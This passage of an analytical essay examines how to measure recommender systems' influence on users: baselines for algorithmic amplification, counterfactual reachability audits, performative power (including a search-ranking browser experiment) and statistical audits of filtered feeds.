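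If the algorithm had favoured nobody in the first 50 rounds, a large boost produced a ratio of about 4. If the boost had been there from the start, the ratio was about 1 whatever the boost's size, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers. When a strong boost was replaced by a weak one, the ratio fell below 1, so accounts that were still favoured seemed to be at a disadvantage. Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the figures may not apply to a real platform, but the problem arises wherever past rankings have affected whom people follow.

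A ratio of 1 correctly describes what would happen if the platform switched to newest-first tomorrow, but it greatly understates what the platform has done for those accounts since they joined. A baseline therefore needs a starting date as well as a rule. Carroll and colleagues likewise distinguish between forecasting a user's preferences after a change of policy and estimating what she would prefer if the new policy had been in place since her first interaction. The second requires inferring her initial state from data collected under the old policy.

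### The previous algorithm, no personalisation and no platform

A company deciding whether to launch an update wants to compare it with the current algorithm. Using the current algorithm as the baseline leaves out any effects the two versions share. If the old ranking already showed Ruth mostly crime stories each morning, a new ranking that does the same has no influence by this measure. Ten updates that each raise the share of crime stories by one percentage point may each look negligible, though together they raise it by ten.

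Outsiders usually can't run an old version of a recommender. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed that this cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found little sign that the recommender was radicalising users after that date. They could not test whether the change explains why earlier reports were more alarming, because they would have had to recreate the old YouTube.

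Comparing Ruth's feed with one that isn't personalised shows how much of the influence depends on the platform's use of her data. The unpersonalised feed is usually a list of the most popular items, identical for everyone. If the app leads with crime for all its readers, withholding Ruth's data changes little, and the comparison misses the effect common to all readers. Earlier recommendations may also have contributed to the items' popularity. It is also not obvious where personalisation begins, since even a chronological feed uses the list of accounts a person follows.

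Comparing the app with no app at all comes closest to measuring how the platform as a whole affects people. But without the app, Ruth in the example would buy the local paper, which covers crime just as heavily. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite evidence of such substitution from the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, which had little effect on overall consumption of conspiratorial content because users found it elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else the platform offers, including the people on it. When the outcome is a preference, the baseline might be how that preference would shift naturally without any recommender, which researchers have to model because they can't observe it.

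Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's influence from the user's own choices. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched what the real user had watched next, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. The rule-following bots watched less partisan videos on average, especially when the real user watched a lot of far-right content. They conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. However, YouTube was already recommending videos to the real users when they made their choices. The experiment therefore compares relying entirely on recommendations with using them as these people did, and has no baseline without recommendations.

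### The dispute over "amplification"

Much of the debate about baselines concerns the word "amplification", which appears in proposed laws on both sides of the Atlantic. Stray and colleagues imagine a judge who has to decide whether a platform amplified a defamatory article, and find three common meanings of the word:

- The article reached more people than it would have under some other design. The judge then needs a baseline, and Stray and colleagues argue that neither a chronological feed, a textbook algorithm nor the platform's previous version is a natural or impartial choice.
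- The platform distributed the article. Since a slate has limited room, showing anything means not showing something else, so on this reading every recommendation amplifies.
- The user didn't ask for the article, or couldn't tell why it appeared. But people use news recommenders partly to find things they would not have known to ask for.

They conclude that the term is too ambiguous for legislation. A year later, in *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) proposed a narrower term for research, relative algorithmic amplification, which is the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant". A measure of it should specify the content of interest and the baseline, count impressions rather than clicks or shares, separate the algorithm's effect from that of human behaviour, and state a time horizon. A claim about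 Ruth's app might read: "In the first month, stories that our raters labelled as crime got 40% more impressions under the current ranking than under newest-first, with readers behaving the same way under both."

The last two requirements are the hardest to meet. Users and publishers adapt to a new algorithm, sometimes over three to six months. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. A trial on half of a platform's users also affects the other half, because the two groups interact.

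Audits can use bots to hold user behaviour constant. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an audit of X, formerly Twitter, in which simulated users with fixed political leanings browsed both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. They followed the same behavioural rules throughout, but a click in one feed could still affect what the platform showed in the other.

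Amplification measures what the recommender does to the slate, but influence on users includes how Ruth's clicks, beliefs and preferences respond to it. Holding behaviour constant would therefore remove the response that a measure of influence should capture.

Despite the proposal, EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) finds that amplification still has no standard definition. It quotes Oliver Marsch of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, who distinguishes between visibility that follows from a system's ordinary logic and visibility beyond what one would expect from that logic. He considers the second more relevant, and gives the hypothetical example of a chief executive who orders a boost for his own posts. If the system's ordinary logic is the baseline, an engagement ranker that routinely favours outrage does not amplify it.

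Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a baseline for some purposes. If a post is plainly harmful, one can count how many people saw it, and if the worry is unequal attention, one can measure how unequally impressions are distributed. Both figures are useful, but neither measures what difference the recommender made to anyone.

### Changing the user instead of the recommender

Suppose an Instagram user sees nothing but dog videos. The algorithm may have boxed her in, or she may simply ignore everything else. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, propose to find out by asking what the same algorithm would recommend if the data about its users were different. An auditor chooses which changes to allow, takes the next recommendation as the outcome, and summarises the results in a number. One such number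 is reachability,

max_w P(Y^w = k)

where w is a version of the user's rating history with at most B ratings changed, Y^w is what the system would then recommend, and k is the item in question. If no permitted edit gives a job seeker a reasonable chance of seeing jobs in a new industry, those jobs are out of her reach. A second metric, stability, leaves her history alone, changes the data of up to B other users, and records the largest resulting change in her recommendations. An auditor can calculate both by querying the system, without knowing how it works inside.

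*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends these metrics over several steps. Past reachability measures how a user's recommendations could have differed if she had given different ratings to items she has already seen. If rating cat videos badly last month would have given her a more varied feed today, her narrow feed does not by itself show a lack of control. Future reachability measures how her recommendations could change if she changes her ratings from now on, with the system responding at each step. If she starts rating dog videos highly and the feed keeps showing cats, she has little control over it.

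The paper tests the metrics on a million film ratings from MovieLens. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network, but also left their recommendations more exposed to other people's ratings. The effect of randomness is less clear, as the paper concludes at one point that it harms reachability and at another that it helps. In the tests, editing the last five steps sometimes multiplied a film's chance of recommendation by about a thousand when recommendations were nearly deterministic, and by at most ten when they were more random.

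A related proposal, *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020), applies the same kind of comparison to pairs of users. For example, a rule might require a platform to treat left-leaning and right-leaning users alike when it selects articles with medical advice about COVID-19.

These metrics measure the user's power over the recommender, but a user can have that power while the recommender still influences her. Ruth's app might score well on reachability because it would offer archaeology as soon as she rated one such story highly, while its steady supply of crime stories makes her more anxious about going out. The metrics also vary the user's behaviour without accounting for its causes. If the feed gave her a taste for cat videos, her past ratings are partly a result of the feed.

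### Is the definition free of value judgements?

The formal definition of influence is supposed to leave open whether the influence is good or bad. A critic can object that choosing the outcome, distance measure and baseline requires value judgements.

Someone who measures Ruth's reading about crime rather than her reading about gardening has decided that crime matters more. The result can also depend on how one combines measurements of different people. Stray and colleagues note that in the Twitter study, amplification of individual politicians was not associated with their party, while amplification of whole parties could still differ. Choosing a distance takes judgement too, as with the costs set earlier between sport, science and politics, and Akpinar and colleagues call their own measure "subjective".

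Value judgments affect a definition of influence most directly through the choice of baseline. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose that regulators compare each user's feed with a "natural" one drawn from content she has consented to see, such as posts by friends and pages she follows. By default, they draw this baseline feed at random from that content. They defend this choice by arguing that users should have more control over what they see. This is a reasonable political position, but someone who cares more about accurate information could reject it, especially because the baseline feed of a person who enjoys conspiracy theories will contain them, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge.

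The reply is that researchers can state these choices openly, and the result is then a matter of fact. Bower and colleagues, for example, measure the share of viewed recommendations that goes to the top 1% of accounts, and they state their assumption that such concentration is unfair. A reader who thinks it fair can still check the percentage and accept it.

I find the reply convincing about the number, but the choice of which number to report can still mislead. The publisher of Ruth's app can truthfully say that its ranking has no effect on crime reading compared with the previous version, while a campaigner can truthfully say that the ranking triples crime reading compared with chance. Stray and colleagues recommend comparing more than two algorithms, which makes such selective reporting harder. Naming the decision that the comparison is meant to inform also helps. For example, a regulator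 considering a compulsory newest-first option needs the newest-first baseline, including its bias towards frequent posters, because that is the feed people would get.

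## Influence on behaviour: performative power

When Ruth's app predicts that she will open the storm story, it puts the story at the top of her slate. This makes her more likely to open it, so the prediction helps cause the click. Comparing her feed with a baseline shows how much difference that ranking made. A regulator may also want to know how much the app could change people's behaviour by choosing a different ranking, which is what performative power measures.

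### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast the economy because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. A performative prediction can make itself come true, as the recommendations did in Ruth's case, or make itself false, as when drivers hear a forecast that a road will be clear and fill it.

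In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate would get 30% of the vote after a forecast of zero, plus half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. A forecast of 40% would produce a vote of 50%, but a forecast of 60% would produce a vote of exactly 60%.

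A recommender makes a separate prediction for each user and item. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the performative prediction framework in 2020 to describe the joint effect of these predictions. Its central device is the distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside a predictive model and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that the platform would collect after deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples with known outcomes, assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

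The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were used before it. This is reasonable if Ruth's clicks depend only on today's slate. But if a year of cycling stories has made her more interested in cycling, she won't click as she did last year even if the platform returns to the model it used then. Some later versions of the framework drop this assumption.

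### The definition, applied to watch time

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define the performative power of a platform as

P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- z(u) is the data of participant u under the platform's current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what that participant's data would be if the platform took action f instead. Both are potential outcomes.
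- dist is a distance between two data points, chosen by the investigator.
- E averages that distance over whatever is random in the participant's behaviour.
- U is the set of participants and |U| their number, so the sum divided by |U| is the average distance per person.
- F is the set of actions open to the platform. The supremum, sup, is the largest average that any of these actions would produce, or the value that the averages approach if none is largest.

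Hardt and colleagues apply this to viewers of a video platform. The data point can be the time a viewer spends on a genre, such as radical content, and the distance is then the absolute difference in minutes. Suppose an app has 1,000 viewers who each watch 30 minutes of political video a week, and it could make three changes.

| Action | What viewers would do | Average effect (minutes) | Average individual change (minutes) |
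|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pictures for political videos | All watch 31 minutes | +1 | 1 |
| Political videos at the top | All watch 34 minutes | +4 | 4 |
| Finer personalisation | Half watch 40 minutes, half watch 20 | 0 | 10 |

The app's performative power is 10 minutes, the largest figure in the last column. It is the same whether or not the app ever makes the change.

The baseline here is always the current algorithm, and the formula compares each person with herself. It would therefore capture the case of Ruth and Omar, who swapped opinions about the tax while the population's distribution stayed the same. The result depends heavily on F. If F includes closing the app, and viewers wouldn't find political videos elsewhere, P is at least 30 minutes. Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of actions, participants and data to the investigator. They also separate power from harm. A large P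 is a reason to examine a platform more closely, but showing that anyone is worse off requires further argument.

### Learning and steering

A platform that predicts behaviour can reduce its errors by learning the patterns in its current data or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Suppose half the viewers of a video app watch for 10 minutes and half watch for 30, and the two groups can't be distinguished from the data. The best single prediction is 20 minutes, which is always wrong by 10, so the average squared error is 100. Deploying this model doesn't change how long people watch. Another model predicts 25 minutes and ranks episodes of a series above single videos. Its average squared error on the old data is 125. But after it is deployed, the viewers who used to leave after 10 minutes stay for 20, the others still watch for 30, and the error falls to 25.

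Let φ be the old model and θ the new one, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of θ on data with distribution D. The error after deployment, or performative risk, splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

In the example, this is 25 = 125 + (25 − 125). Learning minimises the first term, so a firm that only learns keeps the 20-minute model. A firm that steers accepts a worse fit to the old data because the term in brackets more than offsets this. To find such a model, it has to run experiments or predict how people will respond, since the old data do not show that viewers would stay longer for a series.

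Retraining on new data wouldn't reveal it either, because the 20-minute model keeps producing data on which it is the best choice. This property is called performative stability, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber. The split also applies if the platform's goal is revenue or watch time instead of accuracy. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) applies the theory to a toy model of traffic navigation.

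Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits what a firm can gain from steering:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

PR is the performative risk, θ_SL is the model a firm learns from past data, and θ_PO is the model with the lowest risk after deployment. L is the most that the error can change when the data change by one unit. If no available action moves people's data much, the data after deployment will resemble the data before, and a model fitted to the old data will be close to the best.

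In the example, L is 30 per minute and P is 5 minutes, because half the viewers watch 10 more minutes. The bound is 4 × 30 × 5 = 600, but the actual gain from steering is only 75. If no action could change watch time by more than 0.1 minutes on average, the gain could not exceed 12. So a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering, but a firm with a lot of it may or may not gain much.

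### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study how market conditions affect performative power by modelling people who adapt to a platform's rules, such as video makers, rather than viewers. In their model, a platform uses a rule to accept or reject each participant, and participants change their features to be accepted if they gain more from acceptance than they lose by changing.

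Suppose promotion on a platform is worth £100 to a video maker, and her best alternative elsewhere is worth £60. She will spend at most the difference, £40, on meeting the platform's requirements. If her videos naturally run for 30 minutes and each minute of change costs her £5, the platform can get any length from 22 to 38 minutes out of her. A change of rule could at most move her from one end of this range to the other, which is 16 minutes. The general bound is

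P ≤ 2LΔγ

where Δγ is the surplus, here £40, and L is now the largest change in features per unit of cost, here 0.2 minutes per pound. If she had no alternative, the surplus would be £100 and the bound 40 minutes. A monopoly therefore has no power in this model unless it offers something better than the outside option.

Personalisation lets the platform reach the limit for everyone at once. A single rule such as "at least 35 minutes" affects only makers whose videos would otherwise run for 27 to 35 minutes. Those above 35 already comply, and those below 27 won't find it worthwhile to. With a separate rule for each maker, the platform can get each one to change as much as she is willing to.

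Competition can eliminate performative power. When two firms offer identical services and participants always choose the better deal, each firm ends up with the most lenient rule it can use without making a loss. If it tightens the rule, participants switch to the rival without changing their behaviour. Hardt and colleagues find that P is then exactly zero for each firm, however much participants value the service.

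This result assumes that competing services are perfect substitutes and that people respond rationally to rules they fully know. A rival service isn't a perfect substitute for a viewer who has spent years training one feed, because the viewer can't transfer that feed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that models of this kind predict sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur in reality.

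People can still be influenced when each firm has little performative power. In another version of the model, participants divide evenly among C firms, and each firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. If ten apps each have a tenth of the audience, each may have little performative power, even though a ranking style they share shapes what everyone watches.

### Why experiments usually give lower bounds

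The third row of the video app's table is the hard one to measure. A trial that assigned viewers at random to finer personalisation would find that both groups watch 30 minutes on average, and would report an effect of zero. The individual changes of +10 and −10 cancel out. In general,

average of |z_f(u) − z(u)| ≥ |average of z_f(u) − average of z(u)|

An experiment estimates the right-hand side, so it gives a lower bound on the left. If the publisher tested all three changes, it would measure average effects of 1, 4 and 0 minutes and could conclude only that P is at least 4, when it is actually 10.

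As with the tax ratings, comparing full distributions, or groups surveyed before the trial, can recover some of what the averages miss.

Testing fewer actions also lowers the estimate. P is a supremum over all actions in F, including ones no investigator has thought of, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. It is therefore much easier to show by experiment that a platform has a lot of power than that it has little.

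Random variation in behaviour creates the opposite problem. Suppose Ruth watches 20 minutes in a tiring week and 40 in an easy one, both kinds of week are equally likely, and a new ranking does not affect how long she watches. If her week would have been equally tiring under both rankings, the distance between her two potential outcomes is always zero. If we instead treat the outcomes as independent draws, they differ by 20 minutes half of the time, so the expected distance is 10, the same as for finer personalisation, even though the new ranking has no effect.

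No experiment can show which calculation is right, because nobody can observe Ruth's week under both rankings. One solution is to define z(u) as the probabilities of her possible actions rather than the actions she happens to take. Those probabilities are the same under both rankings, so the distance is zero. The lower bound from average effects also avoids this problem, because chance variation averages out in a large enough trial.

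### From display position to a lower bound

Hardt and colleagues use probabilities this way in their discrete display design, which derives a lower bound on performative power from the effect of an item's position. The design applies to platforms that score items and fill a small number of slots in order of score.

Suppose a slate has two slots, with story A in the first and story B in the second. Ruth will choose A with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.10 and neither with probability 0.60. If the app swaps the stories, these probabilities become 0.18, 0.20 and 0.62. Her data point is the list of all three probabilities, and the distance between the two lists is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.24. This is twice the total variation distance.

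Small changes to the scores can swap the top two items for every user, so the swap is one of the actions in F, and P is at least the average distance it causes. That distance is at least the change for the top item alone, which is 0.12 here. The average size of this change across users is at least the size of the average change, β, which researchers usually report as the effect of position. Therefore P ≥ β.

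The last comparison holds across a whole platform only if what one person sees does not affect what another person chooses. Otherwise an effect measured by swapping items for a few users might grow or shrink when the platform swaps them for everyone. The assumption seems reasonable for advertisements next to search results, but less so for a social feed where people share posts with each other.

With this method, older studies can provide evidence of power. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared advertisements whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between two positions. Moving from the second position to the first gained an advertisement 0.0048 clicks per showing, so P ≥ 0.0048. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is 21% of the roughly 0.023 clicks per showing that an advertisement in the second position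 gets. A small P may mean only that people rarely do the thing being measured, so it is risky to compare values of P from different settings.

### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power on Google and Bing without the companies' cooperation. Like recommenders, search engines rank items.

The researchers built a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged search results on the user's own computer. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. On Google there were seven arrangements: the original page, three that swapped two of the top three ordinary results, and three that hid advertisements or Google's Shopping boxes, one of which also included a swap. If someone reloaded a page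 or repeated a query, the arrangement stayed the same. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the query or the website.

Eighty-five people took part between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks on pages the extension couldn't reliably identify. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

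The extension could hide page elements but never added any, so the researchers measured the effect of adding a box or advertisements by comparing pages that showed them with pages where the extension had hidden them.

| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the first ordinary result loses |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
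| Shopping box and advertisements added | 44% |
| Box added and result moved down one place | 53% |
| Box and advertisements added and result moved down one place | 66% |

The first two rows cover all Google searches, and the others cover only searches for which Google would have shown a Shopping box. These searches made up 3.2% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks across all the arrangements, so the figures in those rows are less certain.

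Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Performative power over clicks on that result is therefore at least 0.19, which means that the move changed whether the user clicked on it in at least 19 out of 100 searches. Moving it down two places raises the bound to 0.27.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that learned only from clicks would therefore produce data that confirmed almost any of these orders, much like the 20-minute model. Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there, so Google's order still reflected relevance to some extent.

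The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so they may not represent search users in general. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. The effect on Bing appeared even larger, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that one altered page doesn't affect how people behave on the next, which is one reason the researchers kept the changes small. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because users noticed the worse results.

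The study was a response to a European antitrust case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its results and shown its own in prominent boxes. To estimate how much of a rival's traffic this could affect, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that 80% of its visitors come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while it is among the top two results. They take a loss of 66%, reduced by a fifth to allow for a weaker effect in second place:

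0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Google could then redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic. They call this estimate conservative, which I doubt, since it combines the largest effect they measured with an assumed figure for the time spent in the top two. Using only the 44% loss from a one-place move would give about 20%. The calculation still shows why a high market share isn't enough for performative power. If position had no effect on clicks, the estimate would be zero even if every visitor came from Google.

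*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows that one can sometimes estimate a platform's effect on consumption from data recorded over time, without an experiment. The method relies on outside events that change what people consume, and on a platform that adjusts its recommendations in response, whereas standard methods need similar users to have received different treatment.

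*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes performative power from outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person affects what happens to that person. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose testing for outcome performativity by giving groups different predictions and checking whether their outcomes are distributed differently. The test works in many settings, but some allow too few interventions to reveal an effect, so a negative result from a small trial is weak evidence that there is none.

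### A changed person or a changed menu

Moving a search result down one place reduced its clicks by 44%. The move took 40 milliseconds, so it is unlikely to have changed anyone's tastes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues attribute such effects to people's responses to layout, limited capacity to process information and trust in the search engine. Trust may affect clicks by changing beliefs, because people who expect the best answer at the top may think less of a page further down.

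Performative power gives the same value for different kinds of influence. Suppose a video app gets Ruth to watch 10 more minutes of cycling a week. The app may have moved cycling videos to the top of her slate without changing her interests, or a year of cycling videos may have made her a keen cyclist who would now search for them on any app. If the data point is watch time, the distance is 10 minutes in both cases. Showing her the old slate again would help distinguish the two cases, but she might keep watching out of habit, and preferences cannot be determined from choices alone.

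The measure can also miss a change in the person entirely. Ruth's new interest in archaeology, for example, does not change her behaviour as long as the app has nothing about it.

The formula also allows z(u) to be a belief, such as Ruth's confidence that the library will close, with distance measured in percentage points. The platform's logs do not contain that number, so an investigator would have to ask her.

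## Influence on beliefs: audits and direct elicitation

One way to find out whether a feed has changed a user's beliefs is to ask the user. An auditor can also compare the feeds that two recommendation policies would show and work out how much the user's decisions could differ as a result, without contacting the user.

### Two copies of the same reader

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah define a criterion for auditing filtering algorithms, called decision robustness. Two hypothetical users are identical in every way, including what they already believe. One sees feed Z and the other sees feed Z′, and both then answer the same questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, where to eat and what to buy. The filtering algorithm is decision-robust if, for any set of questions, nobody could tell with high confidence from the two sets of answers that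 the algorithm had used different inputs.

The inputs, x and x′, are the information the algorithm uses to fill a feed, such as a reading history. In the rule about COVID-19 advice, x describes a left-leaning user and x′ a right-leaning one. The test then compares two inputs to one algorithm, but it can also compare two recommender policies if Z comes from one and Z′ from the other.

Suppose each feed has m items, and the algorithm draws every item from a probability distribution with parameters θ, such as the average political slant. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

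H₀: θ(x) = θ(x′)  H₁: θ(x) ≠ θ(x′)

Choosing H₁ when H₀ is true is a false alarm, and the auditor limits its probability to ε. Choosing H₀ when H₁ is true is a miss. A test that always chose H₀ would never raise a false alarm but would miss every difference. Cen and Shah therefore use the test that misses least often among unbiased tests, which are more likely to report a difference when there is one than when there is none. They formally define an algorithm as decision-robust if this test misses with probability at most α. That inequality seems to be reversed. If the best test rarely misses, the decisions reveal the feed, so the definition in words requires it to miss often.

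The auditor has no decisions to test, only feeds. However, the inputs affect decisions only through the feed:

x → θ(x) → Z → decisions

By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. So for any test on Ruth's decisions, some test on the feeds does at least as well. If the feeds cannot be told apart, her decisions cannot be either, whatever questions she is asked and however she decides.

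### The most gullible user

Cen and Shah model the user their audit protects as someone who sees a feed Z, forms a belief L(Z), and picks the option that looks better given that belief. The rule L varies from person to person. In their example about vaccines, beliefs range from −1 (vaccines are ineffective) to 1 (vaccines are effective). After a run of anti-vaccine posts, an easily influenced user might end up at −0.8, while a stubborn supporter stays at 1.

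In statistics, a rule like L is an estimator, which turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. The minimum-variance unbiased estimator is the one whose guesses vary the least among all estimators that are right on average. Cen and Shah call the hypothetical person who forms beliefs using this estimator the "most gullible user". The stubborn supporter is less gullible because something other than the feed determines her belief, and so is someone who skims the headlines, because her beliefs follow the feed less closely.

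The name "most gullible" is slightly misleading, because another user's belief can move further. Suppose a reader triples the average slant of what she reads. Her estimator is biased, and her belief moves three times as far as the "most gullible" user's. Her decisions still reveal no more about the feed, because tripling the average also triples its chance variation. The argument from data processing therefore covers her, since it limits what her decisions reveal, but it does not limit how far her belief moves.

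### The audit step by step

The auditor only needs to run the filter on chosen inputs and see the feeds. The procedure for one pair of inputs is:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate ε and a model of the content with r parameters.
2. Run the filter on x and estimate the parameters from the resulting feed, which gives θ̃.
3. Do the same for x′, which gives θ̃′.
4. Report a difference if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − ε)

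Here, I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one item reveals the parameters. The last term is a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom.

Suppose raters score every item's slant, with negative numbers for left and positive for right, and the scores in a feed follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The best estimate of the mean is then the feed's average score, the Fisher information is 1, and the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is 3.84. With 50 items per feed, the audit flags a squared difference of at least 2/50 × 3.84 = 0.154, so the estimated slants must differ by about 0.39 or more. With 200 items per feed, they must differ by about 0.20 or more.

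These thresholds apply to the estimates. The table gives the chance of a flag for various true differences.

| True difference in mean slant | Flagged with 50 items | Flagged with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 71% | Over 99% |

With 50 items and a true difference of 0.3, the test misses the difference about two times in three, so a pass with 50 items is weak evidence that the feeds have the same slant. Cen and Shah write that a pass guarantees that any user's decisions will be indistinguishable under the two feeds, but their theorem limits only how often the test raises a false alarm. For a model with one parameter, the theorem also shows that with long feeds the test misses differences as rarely as any unbiased test could, though even the best test can miss them often.

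A difference that is hard to detect in one reader can still matter across a population. Suppose readers support a tax whenever the average slant of their 50 items is above zero. If the mean slant is 0, half of them will support it. If it is 0.1, about 76% will. An audit of one pair of feeds would flag that difference only 8% of the time, because a single vote is weak evidence about the voter's feed. The result of a referendum could be strong evidence about voters' feeds.

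Testing many pairs helps the auditor detect a true difference. Among 1,000 pairs with a true difference of 0.1, the auditor should expect about 79 flags, compared with 50 by chance alone. But an auditor who tests many pairs cannot fail a platform over a single flag, as the strictest version of the audit does. With 100 independent pairs and no true differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Cen and Shah also offer a version that tolerates flags in some share of the pairs.

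A platform can also pass by making its feeds more varied. The Fisher information in the example is 1 divided by the variance, so if the variance rises from 1 to 4, the threshold with 50 items doubles to 0.78. Cen and Shah welcome this incentive. To pass, a platform might show right-leaning readers some medical advice from left-leaning outlets, and left-leaning readers some from right-leaning outlets. It loses no revenue by doing this if its revenue depends on the average slant but not on the spread. But the gap between the two averages would remain, and so would its effect on a vote that depends on averages.

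### When the assumptions fail

The audit's 5% false-alarm rate depends on the algorithm drawing each item independently. If the 50 items in each feed were ten stories in five near-identical versions each, the feed would contain only ten independent scores, and the audit would raise a false alarm about 38% of the time. Dependence can also hide a real difference. If an app adjusted every feed so that the average slant was exactly 0 for one input and exactly 0.3 for the other, an audit with 50 items would never flag the difference, even though a reader who followed the average could respond to it every time.

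The model of content must also include whatever affects the decision. Two feeds may have the same distribution of slant while one contains a post with the wrong date for polling day. An audit of slant would pass both, even though some readers of the feed with the wrong date would miss the vote. A richer model lets an audit detect more kinds of difference but makes each kind harder to detect. If the auditor estimates the variance of the slants as well as their mean, the cut-off rises from 3.84 to 5.99. When both estimated variances are 1, the 50-item threshold for a difference in mean slant rises from 0.39 to 0.49.

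The theorem's guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit as feeds become very long. In the slant example the 5% rate is exact at any length, but in other models the rate can be far from 5%. Suppose the parameter is the share of crime stories, the true share is 2% for both inputs, and each feed has 50 items. The first feed has a 36% chance of containing no crime stories. When that happens, the estimated share is zero and the Fisher information is infinite, so a single crime story in the second feed triggers a flag. This alone produces false alarms about 23% of the time.

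Users in the basic model learn only from the feed. Cen and Shah argue that outside information makes no difference, because both copies of Ruth have the same friends and hear the same things. This argument holds if what her friends tell her does not depend on the policy under test. If the app gives everyone in town a slightly more alarming feed, Ruth will also hear alarming stories from her neighbours. Her decisions could then reveal the policy even if an auditor could not detect it in her own feed.

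### Feeds and beliefs over time

A platform might behave well during an audit and differently afterwards. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) therefore extends the approach to feeds that develop over time. It models a feed as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next item depends only on the current one. The auditor compares the platform's chain with that of a reference feed.

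The reference feed is supposed to be consistent with an implicit agreement between users and the platform. In one example, it still maximises personalisation and advertising revenue, and leaves out only what serves the platform's "selfish" aims, such as running social experiments on users. Influence from ranking for advertising revenue would then count as zero.

For user u, let Q_u(i,·) be the probabilities of what comes next after item i on the platform, and P_u(i,·) the same probabilities in the reference feed. For U users, the measure is

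V_filter = (1/U) Σ_u max_i ‖P_u(i,·) − Q_u(i,·)‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation as defined earlier. Suppose the only topics are politics and sport. In the reference feed, each is equally likely to come next. On the platform, the next item has the same topic as the current one with probability 0.9. Both feeds are half politics in the long run, so an audit of topic shares would find no difference between them. But after a political story the probabilities differ by 0.4 for each topic, so the measure is 0.8, which reflects the platform's long runs on one topic. The auditor then tests whether V_filter is at most ε₁ or at least ε₂, with no guarantee for values in between.

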